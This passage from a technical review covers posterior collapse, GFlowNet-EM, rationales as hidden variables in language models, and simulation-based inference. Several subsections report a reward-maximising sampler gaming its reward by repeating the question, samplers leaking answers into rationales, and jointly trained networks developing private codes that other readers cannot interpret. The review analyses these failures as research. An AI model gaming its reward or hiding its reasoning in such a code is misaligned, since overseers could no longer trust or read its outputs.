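A rival explanation is that collapse is sometimes the best fit to the data, or at least a local optimum of the likelihood, so training with an exact sampler would lead to collapse too. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) argues for this explanation using a model with a linear encoder and a linear decoder, $x=Wz+\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The likelihood, posterior and ELBO of this model all have exact formulas.

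Suppose the data have variance 0.5 in some direction, and the decoder's noise variance $\sigma^2$ is fixed at 1. The model's variance in that direction is $1+w^2$, where $w$ is the weight on the code. The noise alone already exceeds the data variance, so the likelihood is highest at $w=0$, and this dimension of the code collapses even under exact maximum likelihood. In general, a direction stays collapsed if the noise variance exceeds the data variance along it. If $\sigma^2$ is also trained, the direction can recover, because lowering $\sigma^2$ raises the likelihood and makes the code useful again.

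Lucas and colleagues proved that in this model the ELBO has the same global maximum as the likelihood and no additional local maxima. The proof depends on the decoder being able to rotate the code without changing the likelihood. An independent encoder fits the posterior badly if the columns of $W$ are not orthogonal, but a rotation can make them orthogonal and so raise the ELBO. The two-moment example is also linear and Gaussian, but its decoder has no such freedom. Its posterior can become more independent only if the correlation moves away from the value determined by the data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the bias that Turner and Sahani found.

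Adaptation affects what the model learns even when it doesn't lower the likelihood. The data don't determine the rotation, so the encoder's restriction does, and it selects the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Lucas and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for anybody who wants principal components. If the real causes lie along other directions, each dimension of the code will mix several of them, and the mixing won't show up in the likelihood or the ELBO.

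They also trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 code dimensions on MNIST and counted a dimension as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. The results are averages over five runs.

| Initial noise variance | Collapsed, noise fixed | Collapsed, noise learned | Final noise, when learned | ELBO, when learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% | 1.32 | −1022.2 |
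| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% | 1.18 | −1011.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 1.19 | −1025.4 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% | 1.19 | −1030.6 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27.0% | 1.21 | −1038.7 |

With fixed noise, the results follow the linear theory. With learned noise, runs whose noise level started at 1 or less ended at almost the same level, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 23% to 48%, so the runs had settled in different local optima. The paper acknowledges that the linear theory doesn't predict this. The run with the best ELBO had nearly half of its dimensions collapsed. Some collapsed dimensions are probably surplus, so counting them is a poor measure of failure.

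He and colleagues' experiments are the better evidence about text models. They kept the model and objective the same and changed only how often they updated the encoder. On Yelp, a more accurate encoder led to a better-fitting model that used its latent code, which would not have happened if complete collapse had maximized the likelihood. Lucas and colleagues varied the noise but not the quality of inference, so their nonlinear results can't show how much a lagging encoder contributed. Their noise threshold also doesn't carry over directly to text, because a decoder that outputs word probabilities has no noise variance to set.

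Both mechanisms seem to be real. Fixed noise that is too large causes collapse however good the sampler is, while a lagging encoder can cause it even when a better solution exists. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) offers a third cause as a refinement of these explanations, showing that even slightly nonlinear decoders can have bad local minima in which the model discards information.

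In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that posterior collapse begins abruptly once the decoder's variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction, and conclude that it is not merely a failure of optimization. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) define collapse for individual data points and add a loss for reconstructing the latent code, which encourages the decoder to give different outputs for different codes. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes collapse as partly self-reinforcing.

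Very small noise can cause the opposite problem. A probability density over continuous data has no upper limit, so a decoder that reproduces the training data with ever smaller noise can raise the reconstruction term by more than any finite divergence penalty. *InfoVAE* (2017) points out that the ELBO can grow without limit in such cases while the encoder is very inaccurate.

### Collapse when the prior is a diffusion model

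A new form of this problem arises in *latent diffusion*, a method for generating images. An autoencoder compresses images into codes, and a diffusion model then learns their distribution by learning to turn random noise into codes step by step. The diffusion model acts as a learned prior. The autoencoder is normally trained first and then frozen, so the codes can't change to suit the diffusion model. Codes that are good for reconstructing images are not always easy to generate, so several groups have tried training the two models together.

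The simplest version sends the gradient of the diffusion loss back into the encoder. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025) found that the codes then shrink to almost a single point. The diffusion network receives a noisy code and predicts a combination of the clean code and the noise. A better network can reduce one part of its squared error, but not the other part, which equals the variance of the clean code given the noisy one. The encoder can reduce that variance by making all the codes alike. If every image had the same code, the network could compute the noise exactly and the loss would reach zero.

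*SpeeDiff* (2026) reports the same result on ImageNet photographs. The diffusion model fitted its objective very well, but the codes no longer held enough information to reconstruct the images. The FID was 33.95 after 80 passes through the data, considerably worse than with standard two-stage training. *SpeeDiff* attributes the failure to the lack of feedback from the pixels and adds such feedback to the training.

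Unlike in text models, where the encoder stayed at a fixed prior, in this collapse the encoder and the learned prior move towards each other, as the two sides did for hypotheses A and B. The full ELBO partly protects against this because it includes the encoder's entropy, which rewards spread-out codes. The diffusion loss alone has no such term. *GenFirst* (2026) adds an entropy term and lets the prior's loss shape the codes directly. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* instead places a stop-gradient on the clean code that the network predicts. The loss can still change the encoder through the noisy input, but it no longer rewards the encoder for shrinking the target.

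Even if collapse is prevented, it remains unclear how much the prior should influence the codes. *GenFirst* notes that reconstruction favours codes that keep the details of each image, while generation favours smoother ones. If reconstruction dominates early in training, the encoder can converge to codes that are hard for the generative model to learn.

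## GFlowNet-EM and language models that learn their own rationales

If an encoder can only return an independent Gaussian, the decoder learns causes that fit that shape. GFlowNet-EM (Hu et al.) avoids this by using a GFlowNet as the sampler. A GFlowNet can build a parse tree or a string of symbols whose parts depend on one another. With enough capacity, it could match any posterior. But the sampler can still miss a mode or fall behind as the model changes, and the model then learns from those errors.

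### One round of GFlowNet-EM

1. Draw a real observation $x$. The GFlowNet takes $x$ as an input and builds a hypothesis $z$, using a more random version of its policy.
2. In the E-step, the trajectory balance loss on this path updates the sampler, with $p_\theta(z)\,p_\theta(x\mid z)$ as the reward. The estimate of the total reward is now a function $Z(x)$, because each observation has its own posterior.
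3. If a moving average of the loss is above a threshold, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise the sampler draws a new $z$ for $x$ from its ordinary policy, without the extra randomness.
5. In the M-step, a gradient step on the model raises $\log p_\theta(z)\,p_\theta(x\mid z)$ for that pair.

The sampler can't influence the model through gradients, but it can through data, because it chooses the hypotheses on which the model trains. Each M-step also changes the reward, so the sampler must keep adapting. If it adapts too slowly, training can produce the degenerate solutions that Hu and colleagues warn about.

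### What each safeguard can catch

The loss threshold in step 3 pauses updates to the model until the sampler's loss is low enough. Hu and colleagues lower the threshold during training, because the posterior usually becomes easier to match. In their grammar experiment, they lowered it from 6 to 3. The loss is a squared log-ratio, so an average of 3 corresponds to a typical mismatch of more than fivefold, which is far from an exact E-step.

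A sampler that misses a mode can still pass a check on its loss. In the earlier two-cause mixture, with feature probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose again that the sampler always picks the first cause. If $Z(x)$ is 0.45 when the feature is present and 0.05 when it is absent, the loss is zero on every path the sampler takes. The M-step then removes the second cause. The only sign of the problem is that the two values of $Z(x)$ add up to 0.5, when the probabilities of all possible observations should add up to 1. For sentences or images, there are too many possible observations to compute that sum.

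**Exploratory sampling.** Hu and colleagues flatten the policy's probabilities in step 1 or mix in uniformly random choices. Suppose the sampler gives the second cause a probability of 0.001, and 10% of the training draws are random. About 5% of the draws then reach the second cause, where the loss is large, but the average loss is only about 2.7, which would pass a threshold of 3. The sampler would still learn from those draws within a few updates, because there are only two causes to try. With the 30 grammatical symbols that Hu and colleagues allow, however, a twenty-word sentence has about $10^{37}$ possible parse trees, and random steps are unlikely to build a good one.

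The sleep phase comes from the wake-sleep algorithm of the 1990s. The model draws a hypothesis from its own prior and uses that hypothesis to generate an observation. The sampler then learns to recover the hypothesis from the observation. In a GFlowNet, the backward policy takes the hypothesis apart, and the forward policy learns to rebuild it by reversing those steps.

The sleep phase minimizes the divergence of the model's posterior from the sampler, the reverse of the divergence in the ELBO, so it penalizes missed modes heavily. In the mixture, half of the generated observations come from the second cause, and a sampler that gives that cause a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats on each of them. The sleep phase therefore corrects the error that the threshold allowed, but only if it does so before an M-step reduces the second cause's prior to zero. After that, the model never generates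 an example of the second cause, and the sleep loss doesn't penalize a sampler for ignoring it.

The sleep phase trains the sampler on data generated by the model, which may itself fit the real data poorly. Hu and colleagues point out that the generated observations may also look nothing like the real ones. Early in training, for example, a grammar generates incoherent strings of words, and learning to parse them may not help with real sentences.

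In the grammar experiment, Hu and colleagues also ran ten accept-or-reject Markov chain steps from each of the sampler's draws, using the back-and-forth proposals of EB-GFN. These steps bring the draws closer to the model's posterior before the M-step uses them, but ten steps are unlikely to move a draw from one mode to a distant one.

### Tests with a known answer

The first experiment was the mixture of four clusters with four petals each. Hu and colleagues generated 20 datasets and ran 60 rounds on each, with 1,000 sampler updates and one model update per round. The average log-likelihood per point was −5.77 for GFlowNet-EM, −5.79 for exact expectation-maximization, and −7.26 for a sampler that inferred cluster and petal separately. With the true cluster centres, it was −5.62.

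This was an easy test for joint training. It had only 16 hypotheses, and the model could adjust only the four centres because the prior, the petal offsets and the spread of the points were fixed. Hu and colleagues say that loss thresholding and random exploration made a negligible difference here.

Grammar induction is a harder task, in which the system gets unannotated sentences and has to learn rules that build each one from nested phrases. The parse tree is the hidden cause. The data were sentences of up to 20 words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists have parsed by hand. The sampler starts with the row of words and repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces under a new symbol.

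For a context-free grammar, in which the rules for expanding a symbol ignore its surroundings, a classical algorithm can sum over all the trees exactly. Hu and colleagues could therefore train a baseline without a learned sampler and score every context-free grammar on new sentences without using the sampler that trained it. They also used an F1 score, from 0 to 100, to measure how closely the trees matched the linguists' trees. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the F1 score.

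| Training method | Negative log-likelihood per word | F1 against human trees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over all trees | 5.61 | 39.5 ± 7.0 |
| Exact samples from the posterior | 5.74 | 31.2 ± 6.1 |
| Markov chain, 1,000 steps | 5.88 | 22.3 ± 1.0 |
| GFlowNet-EM | 5.70 | 34.9 ± 3.4 |
| GFlowNet-EM with a tree-shape prior | 5.79 | 48.4 ± 1.4 |
| GFlowNet-EM, richer grammar | at most 5.46 | 38.7 ± 1.9 |

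The learned sampler did slightly better than exact samples. It can't really be better, so the difference is probably noise or a helpful bias in the network. This is good evidence that joint training with all the safeguards can produce a sound model, because the score doesn't depend on the sampler.

The tree-shape prior is an energy function that Hu and colleagues trained on the shapes of the human trees. It multiplied the reward at the start of training and faded out over 10,000 steps. It raised the F1 score by 13.5 points, but the grammar fitted the sentences slightly worse. The sentences alone therefore don't determine the linguists' trees, and a grammar that fits the sentences better won't necessarily produce trees closer to the linguists'. The higher F1 score also may not reflect much better analysis of the sentences. Hu and colleagues report that with this prior the parses "collapsed"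 to right-deep trees, which branch almost entirely to the right, and such trees score well because English is mostly right-branching.

The richer grammar lets a rule depend on the symbol above it, which makes the exact sum over parse trees too slow to compute. Its likelihood therefore comes from the sampler's estimate $Z(x)$, which is a valid bound only if the sampler has converged. A sampler that overestimates $Z(x)$ would make the grammar look better than it is. To explain the whole advantage over the simpler grammar, the estimate for a twenty-word sentence would have to be more than 100 times too high, or nearly five nats. That seems unlikely, but the score is no longer independent of the sampler and grammar it evaluates.

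### A frozen grammar and a moving one

Hu and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, removing one technique at a time. In one set, they froze a good grammar, trained only the sampler, and measured it by a bound on the negative log-likelihood. The bound would equal the exact value of 5.65 if the sampler were perfect. In the other set, they trained both and scored the grammar.

| Techniques in use | Sampler's bound, frozen grammar | Grammar's score, joint training |
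|---|---|---|
| All | 5.97 | 5.70 |
| No sleep phase | 8.56 | 5.91 |
| Sleep phase only | 6.03 | 6.08 |
| No exploration | – | 5.70 |
| No Markov chain steps | – | 6.02 |
| No loss on partial paths | – | 5.84 |

With a frozen grammar, the sleep phase alone was nearly as good as all the techniques together, but in joint training it gave the worst grammar in the table. Hu and colleagues suggest that a changing reward is hard to learn without exploration. Another possible reason is that a frozen, well-trained grammar generates fairly realistic sentences for the sampler to train on, while a grammar in early training does not. A technique that works with a fixed likelihood may fail when the likelihood is being trained too.

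Even the best sampler was 0.32 nats per word from the exact value, or about six nats on a twenty-word sentence. Joint training still produced a good grammar with samplers of this kind, perhaps because the Markov chain steps corrected their samples. The sampler's error may also have changed little from one grammar to the next, in which case it would cause little bias.

Hu and colleagues conclude that all the techniques are necessary, but their results don't show this for exploration. Removing it left the likelihood at 5.70 and lowered the F1 score by three points, about one standard deviation.

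The threshold was essential because without it the model tended to collapse, with most of the grammar's symbols receiving almost no probability in the posterior. The two-cause mixture collapsed in the same way on a smaller scale. The threshold's exact value mattered much less. Four schedules (the highest fell from 12 to 6, the lowest from 4 to 2) all ended with a negative log-likelihood between 5.76 and 5.79, and the looser thresholds reached that range sooner. The main experiment's schedule scored 5.76 in this comparison and 5.70 in the main experiment, so differences of a few hundredths in these tables mean little.

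### Images as strings of symbols

In the last experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the encoder of a discrete autoencoder with a GFlowNet. A standard discrete autoencoder, the VQ-VAE, compresses an image into a small grid of symbols, and its encoder picks a single symbol for each position. The GFlowNet chooses the symbols one after another, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. On MNIST digits with a 4 × 4 grid, they alternated 400 updates of the sampler with 400 updates of the decoder and did not need a threshold. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images in nats (lower is better).

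| Method | 4 symbols | 8 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 86.36 | 80.84 | 82.96 |
| GFlowNet-EM | 74.18 | 70.74 | 70.67 |
| GFlowNet-EM, decoder trained on greedy draws | 76.22 | 72.03 | 72.69 |
| Greedy draws and a learned prior | 78.59 | 70.84 | 71.69 |

They estimated these likelihoods from 5,000 weighted draws of the sampler. Such estimates are too low on average, and a bad sampler lowers them further, so the two components could not have improved the score merely by agreeing with each other.

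The "greedy" rows show the M-step's bias on its own. In these runs the decoder trained on the sampler's most probable choice at each position instead of a random draw. Training converged faster, but in the runs without a learned prior the fit was 1.3 to 2.0 nats worse than with random draws, because the decoder learned from a narrower set of codes than the posterior contains. GFlowNet-EM is also slow. The base experiment took about three hours, compared with 15 minutes for a VQ-VAE.

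### Rationales under a frozen language model

We can treat a language model's reasoning as a hidden cause. Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ the answer and $Z$ a *rationale* (or chain of thought), the text the model writes between them. The posterior over rationales is proportional to $p(Z\mid X)\,p(Y\mid X,Z)$, and the language model can compute both factors. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a copy of the language model as a GFlowNet to sample from this posterior. The original model supplies the reward and stays frozen, so the sampler cannot affect the estimator through any of the three routes.

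In one task, the sampler had to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. The available language models gave low probability to plausible stories, so the researchers fine-tuned one on the whole training set and then froze it. GPT-4 rated the completed stories for coherence from 1 to 5. The GFlowNet averaged 3.4, compared with 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 4.3 for the original human sentences.

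In another task, the model had to solve sums such as 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 by writing out steps, with a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. After training on problems with three or four numbers, the GFlowNet got 95.2% right on new problems with three numbers and 40.7% on problems with five. Supervised fine-tuning got 72.1% and 12.8%.

A frozen likelihood can still favor useless text over correct working. Hu, Jain and colleagues also trained a sampler with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that seeks the highest reward. It learned to repeat the question without using the calculator. For the sum above, the repeated question had a log-reward of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the correct working, even though the researchers had put three worked examples before the question to improve the reward.

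They argue that the GFlowNet avoided this failure because it matches the whole distribution instead of settling on one mode. By the same figures, though, a GFlowNet that matched the reward perfectly would repeat the question about 11,000 times as often as it wrote the correct working. The 50 worked solutions they put in the training buffer probably explain more of the success. Without them, accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 22.6%. The sampler seems to have done well because it stayed close to good examples and never fully converged to a bad reward, so a lower balance residual might have made it worse.

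### Refitting the model to its rationales

Hu, Jain and colleagues took an M-step in only one task, classifying sentences about films as objective or subjective. The sampler generated a reason of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model used it to predict the label. For the M-step, the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the sampled reasons and the correct labels. At test time, they sampled ten reasons, had the model predict a label from each, and took the majority vote.

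| Training method | Accuracy, 10 labelled examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasons | 64.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
| Sampler only, language model frozen | 71.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Sampler, then language model refitted | 75.2% | 78.7% | 89.9% |

Refitting helped with 10 and 50 examples but hurt with 20, and the averages are over only three runs, so this is weak evidence in either direction. A single M-step also leaves little time for the sampler and the likelihood estimator to drift.

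For objective sentences, the most common reasons were phrases such as "about a factual event", which make sense. For subjective sentences, the two most common were "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience", at about 26% each. The first doesn't explain why a sentence is subjective, since the prompt calls every sentence a movie review, and it also appeared for 7% of objective sentences. The language model was still frozen when the sampler found these phrases, so they reflect associations the model already had. An M-step on such reasons would strengthen those associations. Accuracy could then rise while the reasons became less meaningful to a reader, which is the meaning error described at the start of the report.

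### Variational training of reasoning since 2025

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is now a standard way to train reasoning, and several papers analyse it as expectation-maximization. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats the chain of thought as the hidden variable and notes that an exact E-step would need a sum over all possible chains. In *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a single language model writes both the rationale and the answer, so training it to write rationales can also change the likelihood it assigns to answers through the shared weights. The labelled answer stays fixed during training, but it constrains the rationale only through the rationale's effect on the model's answer.

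Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train two separate networks. The reasoning model sees only the question, while the sampler also sees the correct answer as a hint, so it can write rationales for questions that the reasoning model would usually get wrong. Training the sampler with the usual ELBO worked poorly in their pilot experiments. They warn of "shortcut reasoning", in which the sampler copies the answer into the rationale. This makes the correct answer very probable but teaches the reasoning model nothing about how to find it.

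Their remedy reverses the divergence, as the sleep phase does, but uses real questions. The reasoning model writes several rationales for each question without access to the answer, so the rationales can no longer leak it. The sampler then trains to imitate them, with more weight on those that lead to correct answers more often. If none of the rationales for a question leads to a correct answer, the sampler learns nothing from that question, so this method can miss modes in a different way.

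The reasoning model then trains on the sampler's rationales, weighted by how often they lead to the right answer and by the ratio of their probability under the reasoning model to their probability under the sampler. In principle, this ratio corrects for a poor sampler, as the importance weights in DNFS do. Zhou and colleagues take its $n$th root for a rationale of $n$ tokens, because the raw ratio is too noisy, and acknowledge that this adds bias. The root removes almost all of the correction. If a 2,000-token rationale is $e^{200}$ times less probable under the reasoning model than under the sampler, its weight falls by only 10%. The weight then depends mostly on how often the rationale leads to the right answer, and for mathematics and code a separate program checks the answer.

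With an open model of 4 billion parameters, the method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training on the original dataset alone, whose rationales came from stronger models, gave 51.4%. Without the answer hint, the method's average fell to 48.2%. These figures measure the accuracy of answers, not whether the rationales follow the posterior. There was also little opportunity for drift because Zhou and colleagues ran only one round. In the main experiments, they kept each original example in the training data alongside the sampler's best rationale, so part of the data was fixed. They leave training over several rounds to future work.

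They also show that rejection sampling (keeping only the rationales that lead to correct answers) and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward both weight each question by the model's current accuracy on it. A question the model gets right 90% of the time counts nine times as much as one it gets right 10% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from rationales it can already find, which is the data route again.

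Some newer methods replace the written rationale with the network's hidden states, which saves computation, but people can't read those states. *ReGuLaR* (2026) uses one language model as both encoder and decoder, and trains the decoder to reproduce written reasoning from the hidden states, so the text constrains what they encode. In *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), a sampler draws a variable number of hidden "thoughts", and written rationales are optional during training. Without them, only the final answer connects the thoughts to anything outside the model.

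### Whether another model can use the rationale

Older work on text classifiers includes a clear case of a rationale that only the model trained with its generator could use. In *cooperative rationalization*, a generator selects a few words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) trained such a pair on the appearance ratings in beer reviews, most of which begin by describing the beer's colour. The generator could learn to select some colour words for good ratings and others for bad ones, as a code between the two networks. The pair reached 76.4% accuracy, against 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole review.

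*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) explains that the joint objective does not prevent the generator and predictor from developing such a code if both are powerful enough. The most effective remedy reviewed in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) was to have the two networks share an encoder. This is surprising, since shared weights usually make it easier for two components to adapt to each other. Perhaps an encoder that must process the whole review for the generator is less able to specialize in a code for the predictor.

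*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model in a way that could in principle produce the same kind of code. The model reads a question and writes a rationale, then the same weights have to produce the answer from the rationale without seeing the question. The reward is the log-probability of the correct answer, and the gradient passes through both the writing and the scoring. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still see the question.

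Two frozen components could act as anchors. One is a baseline, the probability that the original model gives to the answer after its own rationale. In the algorithm as Viteri and colleagues write it, the baseline is the same for every rationale in a batch, so it cancels out when the next step subtracts the batch average. The other is a penalty for rationales that have low probability under the original model. That penalty does discourage a private code, and Viteri and colleagues rely on it to argue that the rationales remain ordinary language.

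They also show that corrupting the rationale lowers the probability of the correct answer more than it does for a model that can see the question. This is evidence that the model depends on the rationale, but a rationale written in a private code would be just as fragile.

Their test with other models is more relevant. Rationales that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for GSM8K also helped Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2 predict the answers, although none of these had trained with it. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not decode a sophisticated code, so the rationales must contain reasoning in plain language. The test is good evidence against a private code but weaker evidence of reasoning, because GPT-2 could also benefit from a rationale that simply states the answer.

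Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested this possibility with reasoning models that had not trained together. They gave one model longer and longer portions of another's reasoning and asked it to solve the same problem. Full rationales often transferred well. But when the receiving model had to answer immediately on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the benefit came largely from the answer being in the text.

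Part of a rationale's value can also be specific to the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model tries to predict another model's answers, with and without a rationale. Llama's rationales improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. A rationale that contains Llama's mistake helps the judge predict Llama's wrong answer but misleads it about a model that got the question right, so the difference doesn't have to come from a code. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) counts separately how often another model's rationale corrects a wrong answer and how often it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

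## Posterior and likelihood networks trained on a simulator's output

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew the true hidden cause of any observation. But scientists who fit a model to data often have a *simulator*, a program that turns parameter values into artificial data. An epidemic simulator, for example, could take an infection rate and a recovery rate and produce daily case counts. Researchers draw parameter values from the prior, run the program, and save the values with the output, so they know which hypothesis produced each dataset.

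Inferring the parameters from real data is harder. The program usually has no formula for the likelihood, because many sequences of internal random choices can produce the same output, and the likelihood sums the probabilities of all of them. *Simulation-based inference* needs only the program's output. One network, the hypothesis sampler, learns the posterior from simulated pairs of parameters and outputs, and a second network can learn the likelihood.

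### Two training signals from the same pairs

Suppose, as in the worked example, that a simulator picks hypothesis A or B with equal probability and then produces a certain dataset with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. In 1,000 runs, about 500 use A, and 400 of those produce the dataset. The other 500 use B, and 100 of those produce it. Counting within each hypothesis gives the likelihoods, 400/500 for A and 100/500 for B. Counting within the 500 runs that produced the dataset gives the posterior, which is 400/500 for A. Neither count depends on the other, so a mistake in one can't affect the other.

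Neural networks do the same thing when the parameters and data are too varied to count. Write $T$ for the parameter values, $x$ for the data, $q(T\mid x)$ for the posterior network and $\ell(x\mid T)$ for the likelihood network. The two losses are averages over simulated pairs,

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(T\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \ell(x\mid T)\big].$$

With enough pairs and flexible enough networks, only the true posterior minimizes the first loss and only the true likelihood minimizes the second. If the networks are separate, all three routes of influence are closed, because no gradient passes between the networks, they share no weights, and the training points come from the prior instead of the sampler. The pairs also rule out meaning error, since the simulator labels a run "A" only if it used A.

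Radev, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) train both networks this way in *JANA* ("jointly amortized neural approximation"). Their loss adds the two averages, and a third network compresses each dataset into a short summary for the posterior network. The training is joint only in that both networks learn at the same time from the same pairs; no term in the loss compares them. Radev and colleagues suggest that future work could let the networks share weights, which would open one of the three routes.

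Researchers can use the two networks to estimate the probability of the data, which is prior times likelihood divided by posterior. They need this number to compare rival models. Radev and colleagues did this for 100 held-out datasets simulated from a model of human decisions, and their estimates were very close to those from *bridge sampling*, a slower method that needs a formula for the likelihood.

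The same ratio checks both networks, since any variation in it across parameter values means there is an error in at least one of them. The check is informative here because the loss does not penalize this variation. A second check, of whether the posterior network's uncertainty is calibrated, can locate the error. In an epidemic model, the posterior network passed this second check on data from the simulator but failed it on data from the likelihood network. The error was therefore in the likelihood network, which produced faster outbreaks than the simulator did.

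### Turning the check into a loss

Schmitt and colleagues use the variation as a training signal. Written out for a dataset $x$, the self-consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SC}(x)=\operatorname{Var}_{T\sim\pi}\big[\log p(T)+\log p(x\mid T)-\log q(T\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution from which training draws the parameter values to compare. In the A-and-B example, the correct sampler gives a ratio of 0.4/0.8 for A and 0.1/0.2 for B. Both equal 0.5, the probability of the data, so the variance is zero.

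For a sampler that picks $T$ in a single step, the expression in brackets is $\log Z-\delta(T)$, where $\delta$ is the balance residual. Adding a constant or changing the sign doesn't affect a variance, so the self-consistency loss is the variance of the residual. It also equals the average trajectory balance loss at the best value of $Z$, because the average squared distance from a number is smallest when that number is the mean. The two losses therefore have the same strengths and miss the same errors.

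Mishra and colleagues prove uniqueness as follows. If the variance is zero, prior times likelihood divided by $q$ equals some constant $A$, so $q(T\mid x)=p(T)\,p(x\mid T)/A$. Because the probabilities in $q$ add up to one, $A$ must be the sum (or integral) of $p(T)\,p(x\mid T)$ over all parameter values, which is $p(x)$. Therefore $q$ is the true posterior.

Only the last sentence needs a known likelihood. The rest of the algebra still holds with $\ell$ in place of $p(x\mid T)$, but $A$ is then the probability that the likelihood network assigns to the data, and $q$ is the posterior implied by that network's likelihood, whether or not that posterior is correct.

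The proof also holds only if the comparison covers every parameter value that the posterior allows, which Schmitt and colleagues state as the condition that $\pi$ has the same support as the true posterior. In practice, both groups draw from the current posterior network. Suppose the true posterior has two modes of equal probability, and the network has the right shape for each but gives the second a probability of only 0.001. The variance is then about 0.048. Mishra and colleagues used 32 draws per dataset in their simplest experiment. That many draws would miss the second mode 97% of the time, and the measured variance would then be zero. The loss on simulated pairs would correct this because it is computed on parameters drawn from the prior, but reliably only for data like the simulator's.

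### Fewer simulations

Schmitt and colleagues add the loss to the ordinary losses on simulated data, aiming to need fewer simulations. The added loss helps because it uses information that the pairs contain only indirectly. Suppose ten runs of the A-and-B simulator happen to use A six times and B four times, and the dataset appears in five of the A runs and one of the B runs. Counting gives A a posterior probability of 0.83. The likelihood counts, 5/6 and 1/4, combined with the known prior of 0.5, give 0.77. The true value is 0.8. The first estimate includes the error from A being overrepresented in the ten runs, which the second avoids by using the exact prior.

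One test with a known likelihood was to locate a hidden source from 30 noisy measurements. With 1,024 simulations, the ordinary posterior network had a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.39 from a reference posterior. Adding the consistency loss reduced this to between 0.27 and 0.32, depending on the number of draws used to estimate the variance.

When the likelihood is learned, the consistency loss links the two networks during training, so each can adapt to the other, though the simulated pairs still constrain both. In the "two moons" test, where the posterior is two separate crescents, 512 simulations with the loss gave a posterior about as accurate as 4,096 without it. In a model whose data were series of 160 numbers, 2,048 simulations gave a discrepancy of 0.88 without the loss and 0.54 with it, with 100 draws used to estimate the variance. This is good evidence because the reference posterior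 came from Markov chain Monte Carlo, so neither network could influence it.

Two other results from two moons are less convincing. With 4,096 simulations, adding the loss reduced the spread of the estimated log-probability of the data from 10.21 to 1.14, which Schmitt and colleagues call a reduced approximation error. But the spread is closely related to what the loss minimizes, so it would also fall if the networks were consistent with each other but wrong. The likelihood network also gave test data a higher log-likelihood at the true parameters, 3.90 with the loss and 2.91 without. This measure is separate from the loss, but the baseline had scored 3.15 with only 512 simulations. A network shouldn't get worse with eight times as much data, so some of the gain may come from a poorly trained baseline.

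They also tested whether a bad likelihood network could damage the posterior through the consistency loss, using a network with only linear units on a model of oscillating gene activity. The main text reports no substantial drop in performance, but an appendix reports a larger discrepancy from the true posterior with the weak network. The weak network therefore probably did some harm, limited by the posterior's own loss on simulated pairs.

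### Real data unlike the simulator's

JANA's guarantee covers only what Radev and colleagues call the "small world" of the simulator. Real data can fall outside it because the prior was too narrow, the simulator leaves something out, or there were too few simulations. The posterior network then extrapolates. JANA includes an optional term that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution, so that unusual summaries can reveal a mismatch, but the term does not correct it.

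The consistency loss needs only $x$, so it can use real observations, whereas the two simulation losses also need the parameters, which are unknown for real data. Mishra and colleagues first tested this on a model with ten unknown means, each with a standard normal prior. They trained on 1,024 simulated pairs and added 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 instead of 0. They then tested on observations centred on values up to 11. Without the consistency loss, the network already failed at 2, where its posterior shrank almost to a point. With the loss and a known likelihood, the posterior was nearly perfect well beyond 3. Even four unlabelled observations gave clear improvements.

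They also used annual numbers of air passengers from 15 European countries to the United States, and modelled each year's change with five parameters per country. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn the network's posterior into a reference posterior from Markov chain Monte Carlo. All the figures are averages over the 15 countries.

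| Training | Simulations | Distance, effect of previous year | Distance, log of noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pairs only | 1,024 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Plus consistency loss on 4 countries | 1,024 | 0.070 | 0.282 |
| Plus consistency loss on 8 countries | 1,024 | 0.054 | 0.170 |
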